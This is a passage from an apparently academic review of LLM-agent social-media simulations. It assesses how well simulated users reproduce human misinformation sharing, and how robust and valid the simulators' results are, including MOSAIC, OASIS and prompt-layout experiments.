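Other studies have compared policies more fairly. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues ran every condition ten times and, within each run, gave all conditions the same network and starting opinions. *COSMOS*, the simulator in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), runs a conversation without moderation and then replicates it with moderation, keeping everything else the same. Either design would make it easier to distinguish a policy's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

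### Contact and a shift of opinion

The evidence on contact is stronger, at least in the size of the effect. Under the full algorithm, the cross-group ratio rose from 0.04 to 0.56 and toxicity fell by 31%. UCB raised the ratio almost as much, to 0.50, but increased toxicity by 13%. The full algorithm's ratio is higher than random mixing could produce, so the algorithm seems to have done more than remove a barrier between opponents.

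Some of the paper's claims about these results don't match its table. Huang and colleagues write that both simpler algorithms increased toxicity, but toxicity fell by 23% with epsilon-greedy. They also write that a reduced standard deviation of stance shows greater diversity of viewpoints, but a reduction would mean less diversity, and the standard deviation rose slightly with their algorithm, from 0.47 to 0.48. Elsewhere, they interpret a growing standard deviation as polarization in one experiment and a large one as healthy diversity in another.

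The paper doesn't discuss the most striking figure in the table, the mean stance of 0.376 under the learned policy, compared with 0.014 without a policy. A positive score means support for anti-abortion legislation, so an evenly balanced population ended up clearly on one side. The policy wasn't rewarded for this shift. More contact doesn't seem to require it either, because UCB achieved nearly as much contact with a mean stance of 0.026.

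The recommender may have shown more posts from one side than the other. The language model may also drift in one direction each time it updates an opinion. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found such a drift in two of three models, averaging +0.022 per interaction for GPT-4.1-mini and −0.029 for DeepSeek on a scale from −1 to 1. At GPT-4.1-mini's rate, a shift like the one in *PolicySim* would take about 16 interactions, but *PolicySim* runs on a different model whose drift is unknown.

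The shift in opinion may also be specific to one run. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues compare their system with HiSim, the hybrid simulator by Mou and colleagues, in five repetitions of ten rounds. The mean stance under the learned policy was 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.013 on the table's scale). The paper describes the settings as the same, and toxicity was nearly identical in the two experiments, at 0.039. The learned policy therefore doesn't always move opinion.

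The same appendix reports an average reward of 0.37 for *PolicySim* and 0.16 to 0.17 for two versions of HiSim. The difference is weak evidence of the policy's quality, because only *PolicySim* was optimised for that reward.

### Who chooses the reward

A bandit algorithm maximizes the reward its designers specify, including parts they may not have thought through. Here, the reward for contact is proportional to the distance between two users' stances. If the author at 0.8 and the reader at −0.6 talk and move to 0.2 and −0.2, the maximum reward from their contact falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The algorithm therefore gets more reward when opponents keep talking without moving closer together. People would disagree about whether that is healthy for a democracy.

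The value of μ is also a political choice. When μ is 4, an angry but substantive reply with a toxicity of 0.25 is worth no more than silence. A lower value would allow more anger in exchange for more contact. The result also depends on the toxicity classifier, which may score some groups' ordinary speech as more toxic than others'.

The misinformation reward requires someone to decide what is false. In the simulation, the experimenters label one post as misinformation and the program tracks who is misinformed. A real platform can see who shares a post but not who believes it, so it would have to treat sharing as a sign of belief, and would then penalise users who share a false story to question it. It would also restrict individual users based on a prediction, possibly without telling them.

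Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing feeds to change attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. Their stated aim was to make conflict more constructive, without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. Because the ten outcomes they registered before the trial included users' own experiences, they found that two of the feeds made those experiences worse. Huang and colleagues also measured stance, but their reward did not penalise the algorithm for changing it. They could add a penalty for moving the average stance, though someone would still have to decide how much movement to allow. A company or government could also promote its own position by rewarding the algorithm for every user who moves towards that position, without changing any other part of the system.

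## Whether simulated users share as people do

A simulated fact-check or feed change can predict what would happen on a platform only if the agents treat false posts roughly as people do. One of the simulations already described reverses the human pattern on the most basic comparison, between false and true news.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times from 2006 to 2017, using verdicts from six fact-checking organisations. False stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category, especially politics. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people, and none in the study went deeper than ten re-sharing steps, while false ones reached 19.

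In *MOSAIC*, agents shared false posts less often than true ones even with no moderation. Each run had nine true posts for every false one, so the last column shows how many shares the false posts would have received if agents had shared them at the same rate as true posts.

| Model | Shares of true posts | Shares of false posts | False-post shares expected at the true-post rate |
|---|---|---|---|
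| GPT-4o | 84 (450 posts) | 2 (50 posts) | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 (378 posts) | 0 (42 posts) | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 (378 posts) | 2 (42 posts) | 6.1 |

Across the three models, false posts received 4 shares instead of the expected 17. These counts are small, and shares aren't independent, because each one shows the post to more agents. But in all three models, false posts received fewer shares, likes and comments than expected.

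Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agents may pass over claims in which they have low confidence. Companies also train commercial models to be helpful and avoid harm, which may make agents less likely to spread dubious claims.

The dates of the articles are a problem for the explanation based on confidence. The true articles date from January 31 to February 28, 2025, but the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so its training data couldn't have shown whether any of those events had happened. Low confidence should therefore have reduced sharing of the true stories too, unless the false ones sounded less plausible or had already appeared in the training data as known falsehoods.

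Running the same feed on a model without safety training would test the other explanation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *OASIS*, but on a different question. Their agents debated whether a novelist should risk trying to write a great book or keep producing ordinary ones. The agents' opinions became more extreme over time, and more so when they ran on a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed. So safety training can change how a group of agents behaves, but the result doesn't show that it makes them share less false news.

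The choice of stories may also matter. For *MOSAIC*'s true items, Liu and colleagues prioritized popular, non-political articles, while the false items were widespread false narratives. Agents may simply have preferred the subjects of the true articles. By contrast, fact-checkers had investigated every true story in the Twitter study, so many were probably surprising or disputed claims that turned out to be right. A simulation would need true stories of that kind for a fair comparison with Twitter.

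The human result also needs a qualification, because the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared when Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared only cascades of the same size. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever their subject. If false stories produce more large cascades, their cascades will also be deeper on average.

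The remaining difference, in cascade size, could come from a small difference in people's willingness to share. Near the tipping point of one new sharer per sharer, raising the average from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average cascade from 10 sharers to 20. To reproduce the human pattern, a simulation therefore needs agents that are slightly more willing to share false stories than true ones, but no special mechanism for falsehoods. *MOSAIC*'s agents are less willing to share false stories than true ones.

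### Paired stories and real cascades in OASIS

*OASIS* seems to contradict *MOSAIC*. Yang and colleagues took four real news stories, on health, technology, entertainment and education, and wrote a false version of each that closely resembled the original. The same prominent agent posted both versions to a network of 196 core agents and one million ordinary ones. The false version drew more related posts than the true one on all four topics.

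However, "related" means similar in wording. The program compared each of 733,824 generated posts with the eight stories, giving more weight to rare words, and counted a post as related if the similarity exceeded 0.2. A post calling the false story nonsense would count towards that story's total. Since the two versions of a story were alike, one post could also count for both, and a false version with more distinctive vocabulary might get more matches for that reason alone. The agents wrote more posts resembling the false versions, but this does not show that they shared or believed those versions more. With four pairs of stories, the result is weak evidence that these agents have the human preference.

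*OASIS* also provides one of the larger tests against real cascades. Yang and colleagues took 198 cascades, each with 100 to 700 users, from two collections of Twitter rumours. They gave the agents the real users' profiles, follow links, earlier posts and hours of activity, then compared the simulated and real curves for size, depth and breadth. The typical error was about 30%. If that is relative to a cascade's final size, a simulation of a 300-user cascade would be off by about 90 users.

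Comparisons between policies can still be useful with an error of that size, because a baseline run and a policy run may be wrong in the same direction. But the recorded users are probably the people who spread the real post. If so, the test leaves out everyone who saw it and didn't share it, which makes it a poor measure of how readily agents share in a normal population.

The simulated cascades had about the right size and breadth on average but were too shallow. This comparison avoids the problem with the Twitter comparison, since the sizes roughly match and so can't explain the difference in depth. Yang and colleagues attribute the shallowness to their recommender and user profiles, which capture broadcasts from accounts with large followings but not the ordinary users who pass a post on. A simulation with this fault could overstate the effect of blocking a few large accounts, because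 more of the spread on Twitter runs through ordinary users.

Yang and colleagues found another difference between agents and people when they repeated a herding experiment using Reddit comments. Some comments started with one like, some with one dislike and some with neither. Agents and people responded similarly to an initial like. After an initial dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while agents gave more dislikes or fewer likes. Agents like these may overreact to early criticism of a false post, which would make any policy that relies on flags or critical replies look more effective than it is.

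### A comparison with 204 people

Liu and colleagues also compared *MOSAIC*'s agents directly with people. They asked 204 Americans about their backgrounds, values and habits, and built one agent from each person's answers. The people and the agents then reacted to the same two mock feeds, which contained 30 posts, 10% of them false. The table gives the average difference in reactions per post, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the reported test statistics.

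| Reaction | People minus agents, per post | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | +2.2 | −1.0 to 5.4 | 0.19 |
| Comments | −1.9 | −5.4 to 1.6 | 0.30 |
| Shares | +0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.04 |

A caption in the paper describes all three differences as not statistically significant, but the difference in shares is significant at the usual 5% level, as stated in the text. Sharing is also the reaction that matters most for spread. The importance of a 0.8 difference depends on how rarely people share. For example, if the agents shared a post 2 times and the people 2.8 times, people would be sharing 40% more.

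The results for likes and comments don't show that agents and people behave alike. A p-value of 0.19 means that a gap this large would be fairly common if there were no real difference. It would also be common if the real difference were 3 likes per post, which is well inside the interval. To show equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were one like per post, these data would fail the test, because the interval extends to 5.4.

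Liu and colleagues' test also makes differences hard to detect. It treats the people's and agents' reactions as independent, although both groups saw the same posts. Some posts are far more popular than others, and this variation widens the interval. Comparing people and agents post by post would remove much of that variation.

Liu and colleagues ran similar comparisons within 52 demographic groups, and in 14 of them found a significant difference in at least one type of reaction. If there were no real differences and the three tests in each group were independent, about 7 groups would show one by chance. Liu and colleagues interpret the other 38 groups as a sign that agents imitate common kinds of people well. But some of these groups must be small, and tests on small groups can easily miss large differences.

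All of these tests pool true and false posts, so agents could match the total number of shares while sharing true posts too often and false ones too rarely. *MOSAIC*'s unmoderated runs suggest that agents make this error.

### Attitudes count too much and contacts too little

Choi and colleagues studied only false claims and asked what makes people believe or share them. They found that belief and sharing are much more closely linked in language models than in people. Each agent received the profile of one respondent from their three surveys, so it can also be compared with that respondent directly.

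A profile had up to three parts. The first gave demographic details such as age and education. The second covered attitudes and behaviour, such as political leaning, trust in science and use of social media. The third described the respondent's personal network, for example by listing the people they discuss health with, which of those people know each other, and each contact's age and politics. One of the claims was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and another was that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity.

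The first two columns of figures give the rank correlation between the models' averaged answers and those of the real respondents. The other columns give the share of the variation in answers that a statistical model could predict from the profiles.

| Survey | Match on belief | Match on sharing | Predictable in people (belief / sharing) | Predictable in language models (belief / sharing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
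| Public health, US, 486 people | 0.24 | 0.28 | 7% / 19% | 83% / 86% |
| Climate change, US, 377 people | 0.29 | 0.15 | 10% / 21% | 76% / 75% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea, 708 people | 0.32 | 0.02 | 23% / 4% | 74% / 58% |

Simulated users match individual people modestly at best, and for sharing in the Korean survey the match is practically zero. Few of the Korean respondents said they would share any of the claims, which left little variation to predict.

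Some of the large gap in predictability is unavoidable, because a model is given only the respondent's profile, while the respondent's own answer also reflects things the survey didn't ask about. Averaging across models widens the gap, as it did for belief and sharing.

To see which parts of the profile mattered, Choi and colleagues removed one group of features at a time from their statistical model and measured how much worse its predictions became. Attitudes and personal networks both mattered for people, but for language models, attitudes and behaviour dominated in every survey, and removing the network made little or no difference. This pattern persisted when the network came last in the prompt instead of first, and when summary scores replaced the detailed answers.

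Choi and colleagues suspect that the models repeat what is common in their training data. Political leaning and trust in science came up often in the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and contacts came up less often. Passages from one open training collection also linked attitudes such as trust in science to misinformation. They note that this doesn't prove the training data caused the error.

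Overweighting attitudes mainly affects who shares a post, while ignoring contacts can change whether it spreads at all. Suppose each sharer shows a post to four new contacts, who share it with a probability of 30% if their circle is receptive to such claims and 10% if it is sceptical. Each sharer then produces 1.2 new sharers in a receptive cluster, where the post keeps spreading, and 0.4 in a sceptical one, where it dies out. Suppose simulated agents ignore their circle and share with a probability of 20% everywhere. If the clusters are equally large, a survey would find the correct average sharing rate, but each sharer would produce only 0.8 new sharers and the post would die out in both.

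Simulations with such agents would also misestimate the effects of policies that work through people's contacts. A feed that introduced the agents to more sceptical contacts could change what they see, but not how their contacts influence them.

There are two reasons to treat this conclusion with caution. Profiles predict little of what people answer in these surveys, so the effect of contacts on any one person may be small, though small effects matter near a tipping point. Choi and colleagues also gave the models a description of each person's contacts, not messages from them. In a running simulation, agents see what their contacts post, and some respond strongly. Baumann and Starnini's agents were far more likely to share a post when more of their contacts supported it, and the agents in *OASIS* followed an early dislike more readily than people did. Language models may therefore neglect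 the social circle described in a persona and still respond too strongly to the reactions they see during a simulation.

### A correlation of 0.41

*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) reports a closer match. Its framework, PANDORA, compares people from six groups (rural, urban, female, male, young and old) with language models given the same identities. Both read arguments for and against rumours from Twitter and Reddit, then judged whether the rumours were true. GPT-3.5's judgements correlated with people's at 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both called half of the rumours true, they would agree on about 70% of them.

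But the other two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, scored 0.12 and 0.03, which correspond to 56% and 52% agreement. Only two people from each group judged rumours after reading the arguments, so a difference between young and old could come from individual differences among four people. The paper also contradicts itself about which group was more accurate, naming younger people in one passage and older people in another. People read arguments written by GPT-3.5, while the models read arguments written by people. The 0.41 therefore shows moderate agreement between one older language model and a few people about what is true, and it doesn't measure sharing.

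### Proposed repairs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, trace the mismatch to how models process social situations. They gave 200 people and 200 agents five short stories, such as one about a friend who leaves you out of a party, and asked 13 questions about each. People used the whole five-point scale, while agents stayed near the middle on questions such as whether they needed more information. Most correlations between agents' answers to different questions also exceeded 0.6, whereas people's answers were only loosely related. Choi and colleagues' finding about belief and sharing looks like another case of this excessive consistency.

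The proposed remedy divides the agent's decision into steps. The agent picks out the relevant social cues, interprets them, sets a goal, and then considers and evaluates possible responses, drawing on a memory of social norms and past encounters. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Reddit discussions. The F1 score for the agents' stances, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The gap between the average simulated and real attitude fell by about half, from 0.108 to 0.052. The gap in the diversity of attitudes fell only from 0.087 to 0.082, so the agents didn't reproduce the range of human opinion much better than before. The experiment didn't test whether the agents share false stories as people do.

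Another approach adds more beliefs to the persona. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) predicted whether particular Americans had judged a claim to be true. They described each person to the model by demographic group and by that group's typical answers in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. On data from PANDORA, accuracy rose from 56.8% with no information about the person to 65.6%. Demographic labels alone made the predictions worse. The 65.6% is the result for the type of belief that worked best, so it probably overstates the gain on new data.

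On a second dataset, accuracy rose only from 88.9%, when the model knew nothing about the person, to 90.9%, so most of its success came from the claim itself. A version trained in two stages reached 92.4% on a follow-up study with new participants, compared with 72.0% for the same model with ordinary training. This is a real improvement in predicting belief, but the persona contains no personal network. Adding attitudes to it does not correct the neglect of contacts that Choi and colleagues found, and might even make the imbalance worse.

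### Whether newer models do better

Many of these comparisons used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The most recent models that Choi and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1-fast, and no model in their study was consistently best. With the original prompt, GPT-5.1 matched Koreans' beliefs much better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, with a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.13. On beliefs about public health, the two were almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.18.

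A more capable model will not necessarily imitate people better. In *BELIEFSIM*, Grok-4-Fast predicted people's judgements less accurately than Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, on both datasets. Models that were better at telling true claims from false ones were not always better at predicting what people believed. To simulate someone who believes a false story, a model has to give answers that contradict its own factual knowledge. Borah and colleagues found that this knowledge did bias the models' predictions, although it was not the main obstacle.

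Newer models also differ greatly from one another. Acceptance rates varied widely between models in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so finding that one model matches people is weak evidence that another does. The experiments had no human comparison, so they can't show which model is most realistic.

### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg see validation as the main unsolved problem of the method. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) accepts their criticism, which it summarises as saying that researchers often judge simulations by how believable the transcripts are instead of by how the agents behave. That standard is lenient for language models, because producing believable text is what they do best. Park and colleagues used this kind of standard when they tested whether people could tell generated conversations from real ones. Agents could pass that test and still not share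 the posts that people would.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues make the opposing case in a 2025 position paper that calls such simulations a promising research method. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, the paper identifies five faults in the method: too little human diversity, systematic bias, a tendency to please the user, results that look accurate but don't reflect the underlying social process, and poor generalisation to new situations. The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence, but disagree about whether researchers should work on these problems while using the method or distrust most of its results until the problems are solved.

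For research on misinformation, the evidence so far favours Larooij and Törnberg. *LLMs are Introvert* and *BELIEFSIM* show that researchers can reduce some errors, which supports the optimists, but neither measures sharing. Choi and colleagues consider simulated respondents useful for exploration and for diagnosing how models differ from people, but not for replacing human respondents.

Of the five faults, an inaccurate process that produces accurate results is the hardest to detect, because the simulation can still match a real curve. *Bias Cascade* (2026) adds that a model can have accurate knowledge of social behaviour and still fail to reproduce the effects found in experiments, because mismatches in individual decisions and in interactions accumulate from one stage to the next. For example, a model might correctly answer that false news spreads faster than true news on Twitter, and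 then simulate a thousand users who prefer true news.

Researchers have not settled on a standard test of whether simulated users behave as people do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls validation methodology "nascent" and lists several approaches. One is to repeat classic experiments with simulated participants, which revealed "hyper-accuracy", or unrealistically accurate answers from the models. *MOSAIC*'s preference for true news may be a related fault. Another approach requires a simulation first to reproduce established findings and then to predict new ones.

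In their 2026 study of news feeds, Li and colleagues distinguish between validating a simulated environment and validating the effect of an intervention. The comparison of *OASIS* with real cascades tested the environment, as did the check of Li, Zhang and colleagues' simulation against the Higgs rumour. A simulator could pass such tests and still mispredict a policy's effect, for instance because its agents obey warning labels that people ignore. The YouTube comparison in the news-feed study tested an effect, but only for reliable news, and the test was easy to pass.

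A similar test for misinformation could use a policy that a platform has already tried, such as the notes on X that Chuai and colleagues studied. The modellers would have to commit to a prediction before seeing the outcome. The language model would also have to predate the published result, because its training data might otherwise include that result.

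## Whether results survive small changes in the set-up

Comparisons with real users test a simulation's realism, or how closely it resembles the world. A simulation also needs to be robust, meaning that its result persists when researchers change something arbitrary, such as the layout of the persona. A run might match a real cascade only because of how the prompt was worded. A result might also survive every rewording and still be wrong about people, for example if all the agents shared a bias against false news.

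In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mostly on realism, and that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. Their October 2026 paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, extends the experiments and changes some of the findings.

### One persona in three layouts

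The simpler of the two experiments is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The game does not involve misinformation, but its fixed rules make it easy to see what a change in the prompt does.

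The persona was a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. Ye and colleagues wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and had two agents with the same layout play each other 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. For DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 point. The October paper gives the rates for GPT-5.2 as 98.2% and 23.0%, and reports these changes in cooperation for all four models:

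| Model | List instead of prose (points) | Table instead of prose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The versions differ in wording. The list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", which the prose mentions only in passing, so the list could describe a more aggressive player. But the table contains the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated nearly as often with the table as with the prose.

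The agents also played against simple programs, one of which always cooperates. Against that program, an agent earns 5 points per round for defecting and 3 for cooperating. GPT-5.2 agents earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose, so they must have defected in practically every round with the table and in practically none with the prose. Yet two agents with the table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. The list, by contrast, changed cooperation by 75 percentage points when two agents played each other, but by an average of 27 against the programs.

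Interaction between agents can magnify the effect of a layout or hide it. To find out whether wording matters in a misinformation simulation, a researcher has to rerun the whole network with the new wording, rather than just ask single agents whether they would share a post.

### A network of 100 agents

The second experiment is closer to a social media platform. Ye and colleagues gave each of 100 agents a short biography and a fixed stance on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents became active. Each active agent saw up to five recent posts by its network neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main outcome was the same-group edge ratio, calculated here from reposts and replies instead of follow links.

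The researchers then rewired the network so that neighbours were slightly more likely to agree, without changing how many links anyone had. This raised the starting network's assortativity from 0.02–0.10 to 0.12–0.20. With GPT-5.2, the change raised the same-group ratio from 0.46 to 0.54, but a further change of similar size had no additional effect. Doubling the feed to ten posts raised the ratio from 0.54 to 0.57. Doubling the memory window from two to four rounds had no significant effect, and neither did making 50% of agents active.

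Random mixing would produce a ratio well below 0.5, because the agents fall into three groups (against, neutral and for). The least homophilous network had a ratio of 0.462 and a reported assortativity of 0.142 for interactions. If both measures use these three groups, the ratio under random mixing would be (0.462 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142), or about 0.37. Even that network was therefore more segregated than chance, and 0.5 has no special significance, although Ye and colleagues interpret the move past it as a shift from mostly cross-group contact to something like an echo chamber.

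The experiment also seems to have used only one network for each level of homophily, so the 30 runs show how much the model's output varies, but not how much two networks with the same homophily differ. That difference may be large. A separate test of who occupies the hubs used four networks, all with the middle level of homophily, yet their ratios were at least 0.69. The gap between 0.69 and 0.54 is nearly twice the effect attributed to homophily.

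### The October follow-up

The follow-up replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with the newer V4 Flash in the network experiment and kept the other three models. It used the same random seed for the runs being compared, which removes some of the variation between them, and corrected for the number of tests. It also compared bulleted personas with prose ones. The table shows the change in the same-group ratio, with an asterisk for statistically significant results.

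| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of bullets | −0.051* | +0.010* | −0.023* | +0.072* |
| 50% of agents active instead of 30% | +0.032* | +0.060* | +0.061* | +0.070* |
| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | −0.011 | +0.039* | +0.038* | +0.058* |
| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | +0.006 | +0.012* | +0.009* | +0.006 |

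For GPT-5.2, two of the May findings reversed. The share of active agents now mattered, and the length of the feed no longer did. Shared seeds make small effects easier to detect, which may explain the first reversal. They don't explain why the feed's effect shrank from 0.026 to 0.006, which could be due to chance, an unreported difference in the code or a change in the hosted model. The May results for memory and activity were "not significant", but for most of the models those settings were not safe to ignore.

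Laying out the persona as prose made the GPT-5.2 and Gemini populations less segregated and the other two more segregated. For GPT-5.2, it lowered the assortativity of interactions by 0.194, a larger change than the 0.145 rise between the least and most homophilous networks in May. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but often replied to or reposted different people, so a check that only counted posts, replies and reposts would have found almost no difference.

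The two versions of the persona differed in slightly more than layout. The bulleted one gave the agent's stance as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose one described it in words. Many researchers would still consider them interchangeable.

### Which changes should matter

Ye and colleagues distinguish design-level changes, which alter the simulated situation, from representation-level changes, which alter only how the prompt presents it. Rewiring the network or lengthening the feed is a design-level change. Turning a list into prose, or renaming agents A and B as Alice and Bob, is a representation-level change.

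A result that changes with the set-up can still be valid. If echo chambers form only on homophilous networks in a simulation, the same may be true in society. The researchers therefore also ask whether a change to the set-up has a meaningful counterpart in human life or social theory. A result that is sensitive to such a change holds only under certain conditions, whereas sensitivity to other changes means that the result depends on how the simulation happened to be built. Some changes of wording have a counterpart, since people also react to whether a game is described in moral terms, and the text of a warning label is part of the policy itself.

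Their audit has five steps:

1. State the claim and what must stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a set margin.
2. List the changes to test. For each, record whether it alters the situation or its presentation, and whether it has a human counterpart.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for deciding whether the claim survives.
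4. Report how much each change affects the result, with its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, scope-limited (it holds under some of the relevant conditions), implementation-sensitive (it depends on arbitrary choices) or inconclusive.

Whether GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably depends on how the simulation is implemented. In May, Ye and colleagues classified the presence of an echo chamber as scope-limited because it depended on homophily. In October, they called it inconclusive because the tests had not shown whether the changes moved the network across a specified echo-chamber threshold. They also acknowledge that their case studies are not preregistered audits.

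Judging whether a setting has a human counterpart leaves room for excuses. The October paper classifies the share of active users and the length of the feed as arbitrary choices, although real platforms differ in both and can choose the feed length. Another researcher could call them real social conditions and, if a result changed with them, report that it holds only under certain conditions instead of reporting that it is fragile. The procedure requires researchers to record their reason before the runs, which at least prevents them from choosing the more convenient label afterwards.

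### Model and persona

The layout of a persona matters so much partly because personas are supposed to make agents differ. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) tested how far they do so when several models share a network, in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They divided 43 personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, among two, three or four models, then rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models. They ran 214 simulations with 20 to 40 agents each, using five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

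The outcome was the number of comments an agent received per post. The table shows how much of its variation the model and the persona each explained.

| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The model gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. A simple classifier could identify the model from a single post or comment 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time. That is far above the 2% expected by chance, so the personas did influence the writing.

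Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model's influence grows as more models are mixed. Their design exaggerates this trend, because the most and least popular models appeared together in one in ten of the two-model runs, three in ten of the three-model runs and all of the four-model runs. That alone would make the model explain more of the variation in larger mixtures. The personas also came from AI agents, which may differ less than people do.

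When agents run on different models, a false post might spread well because the first poster's model writes engaging posts. Most misinformation simulations avoid this by running every agent on the same model, but then that model's habits affect every simulated user.

### Repeating an echo-chamber experiment

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a simulation published by Wang and colleagues in 2025, then replaced its parts one at a time. EASE divides a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. Wang and colleagues had found that agents who hear mostly from like-minded neighbours become more polarized. The replication used GPT-4o-mini and averaged five runs. Polarization is again the variance of beliefs, and neighbour correlation measures how closely an agent's belief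 matches those of its neighbours.

| Network | Rise in polarization, original / replication | Rise in neighbour correlation, original / replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 0.584 / 0.590 | 0.670 / 0.579 |
| Small-world | 0.584 / 0.520 | 0.400 / 0.296 |
| Random | 0.936 / 0.460 | 0.486 / 0.353 |

Sarangi and colleagues describe the replication as a qualitative reproduction, which is fair for the claim that echo chambers form but not for comparisons between networks. Polarization rose most on the random network in the original study, but least on that network in the replication. Running the original team's code also gave figures that differed from the published ones.

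The agents then posted, replied, reposted and liked on a Twitter-like platform, and polarization rose by 0.86. Removing the prompt's reminder of each agent's previous belief cut the rise by about a third, to 0.56. Simplifying the agents' memory as well reduced it to 0.26. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, while keeping the original memory and the reminders, gave a rise of 0.47. But neighbours' beliefs then had a slightly negative correlation, so the population became more polarized without forming like-minded neighbourhoods.

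### What a policy comparison needs

A policy test compares runs, so a change in the set-up that affects every run equally may be harmless. Suppose a policy lowers the misinformation ratio from 40% to 24%, and with reworded personas it lowers the ratio from 60% to 36%. The relative fall is 40% in both cases, so that claim still holds, but the absolute fall changes from 16 points to 24. If the rewording makes policy B better than policy A, the claim that A beats B no longer holds.

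*Bias Cascade* tested whether simulations get the direction of an effect right by repeating 30 classic human experiments with eight recent models. It scored each model by the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.45. Rewording a single role instruction five ways moved its score between 0.22 and 0.59, while doubling the number of agents made no significant difference. Across models, between 21% and 35% of effects went in the wrong direction. In the seven experiments on networks and communication, the category closest to misinformation, the average score was 0.01, so the models were wrong about as often as they were right.

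Sarangi and colleagues also compared two feeds, which resembles a policy test. One feed showed the newest posts by accounts an agent followed, and the other used a recommender based on Twitter data. The table gives the average number of actions per active agent per round over ten runs, with asterisks marking significant differences.

| Set-up | Newest first | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, at most 12 actions | 11.2 | 11.4 |
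| Qwen3.5-4B, at most 20 actions | 15.6 | 16.9* |
| The same, with strict instructions to act realistically | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| The same, with reasoning before acting | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, at most 20 actions, strict instructions | 13.0 | 16.2* |

Depending on the set-up, the recommender appears to have no effect or to raise activity by 25%. In the first row, agents were so close to the limit that no feed could have raised their activity much, so that result alone doesn't show that the feed has no effect.

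A claim that policy A reduces misinformation more than policy B therefore needs the following:

- Repeated runs of A, B and a baseline, with the same network and starting users in each matched set. The baseline also separates a policy's effect from beliefs that drift without any campaign.
- Several false posts on different subjects, since a policy may work on a political slogan and fail on a health rumour.
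- Several models from different developers, with separate results for each. An average could hide a model for which B is better.
- Personas in several wordings and layouts. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) tests an epidemic simulation by substituting synonyms, changing the scenario and changing the agents' names, and all three tests would suit a misinformation simulation. The text of any warning or correction needs the same treatment.
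- Several networks of each kind, with different users as the seed.
- The size of the difference between A and B with an error range, and a criterion for "better" that the researchers fixed in advance.

More runs can't make up for too few false posts. Let P be the number of posts and R the number of matched runs per post. If the true gap between the policies varies from post to post with a standard deviation of τ, and the measured gap varies between runs of the same post with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average gap is

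√( τ²/P + σ²/(P × R) ).

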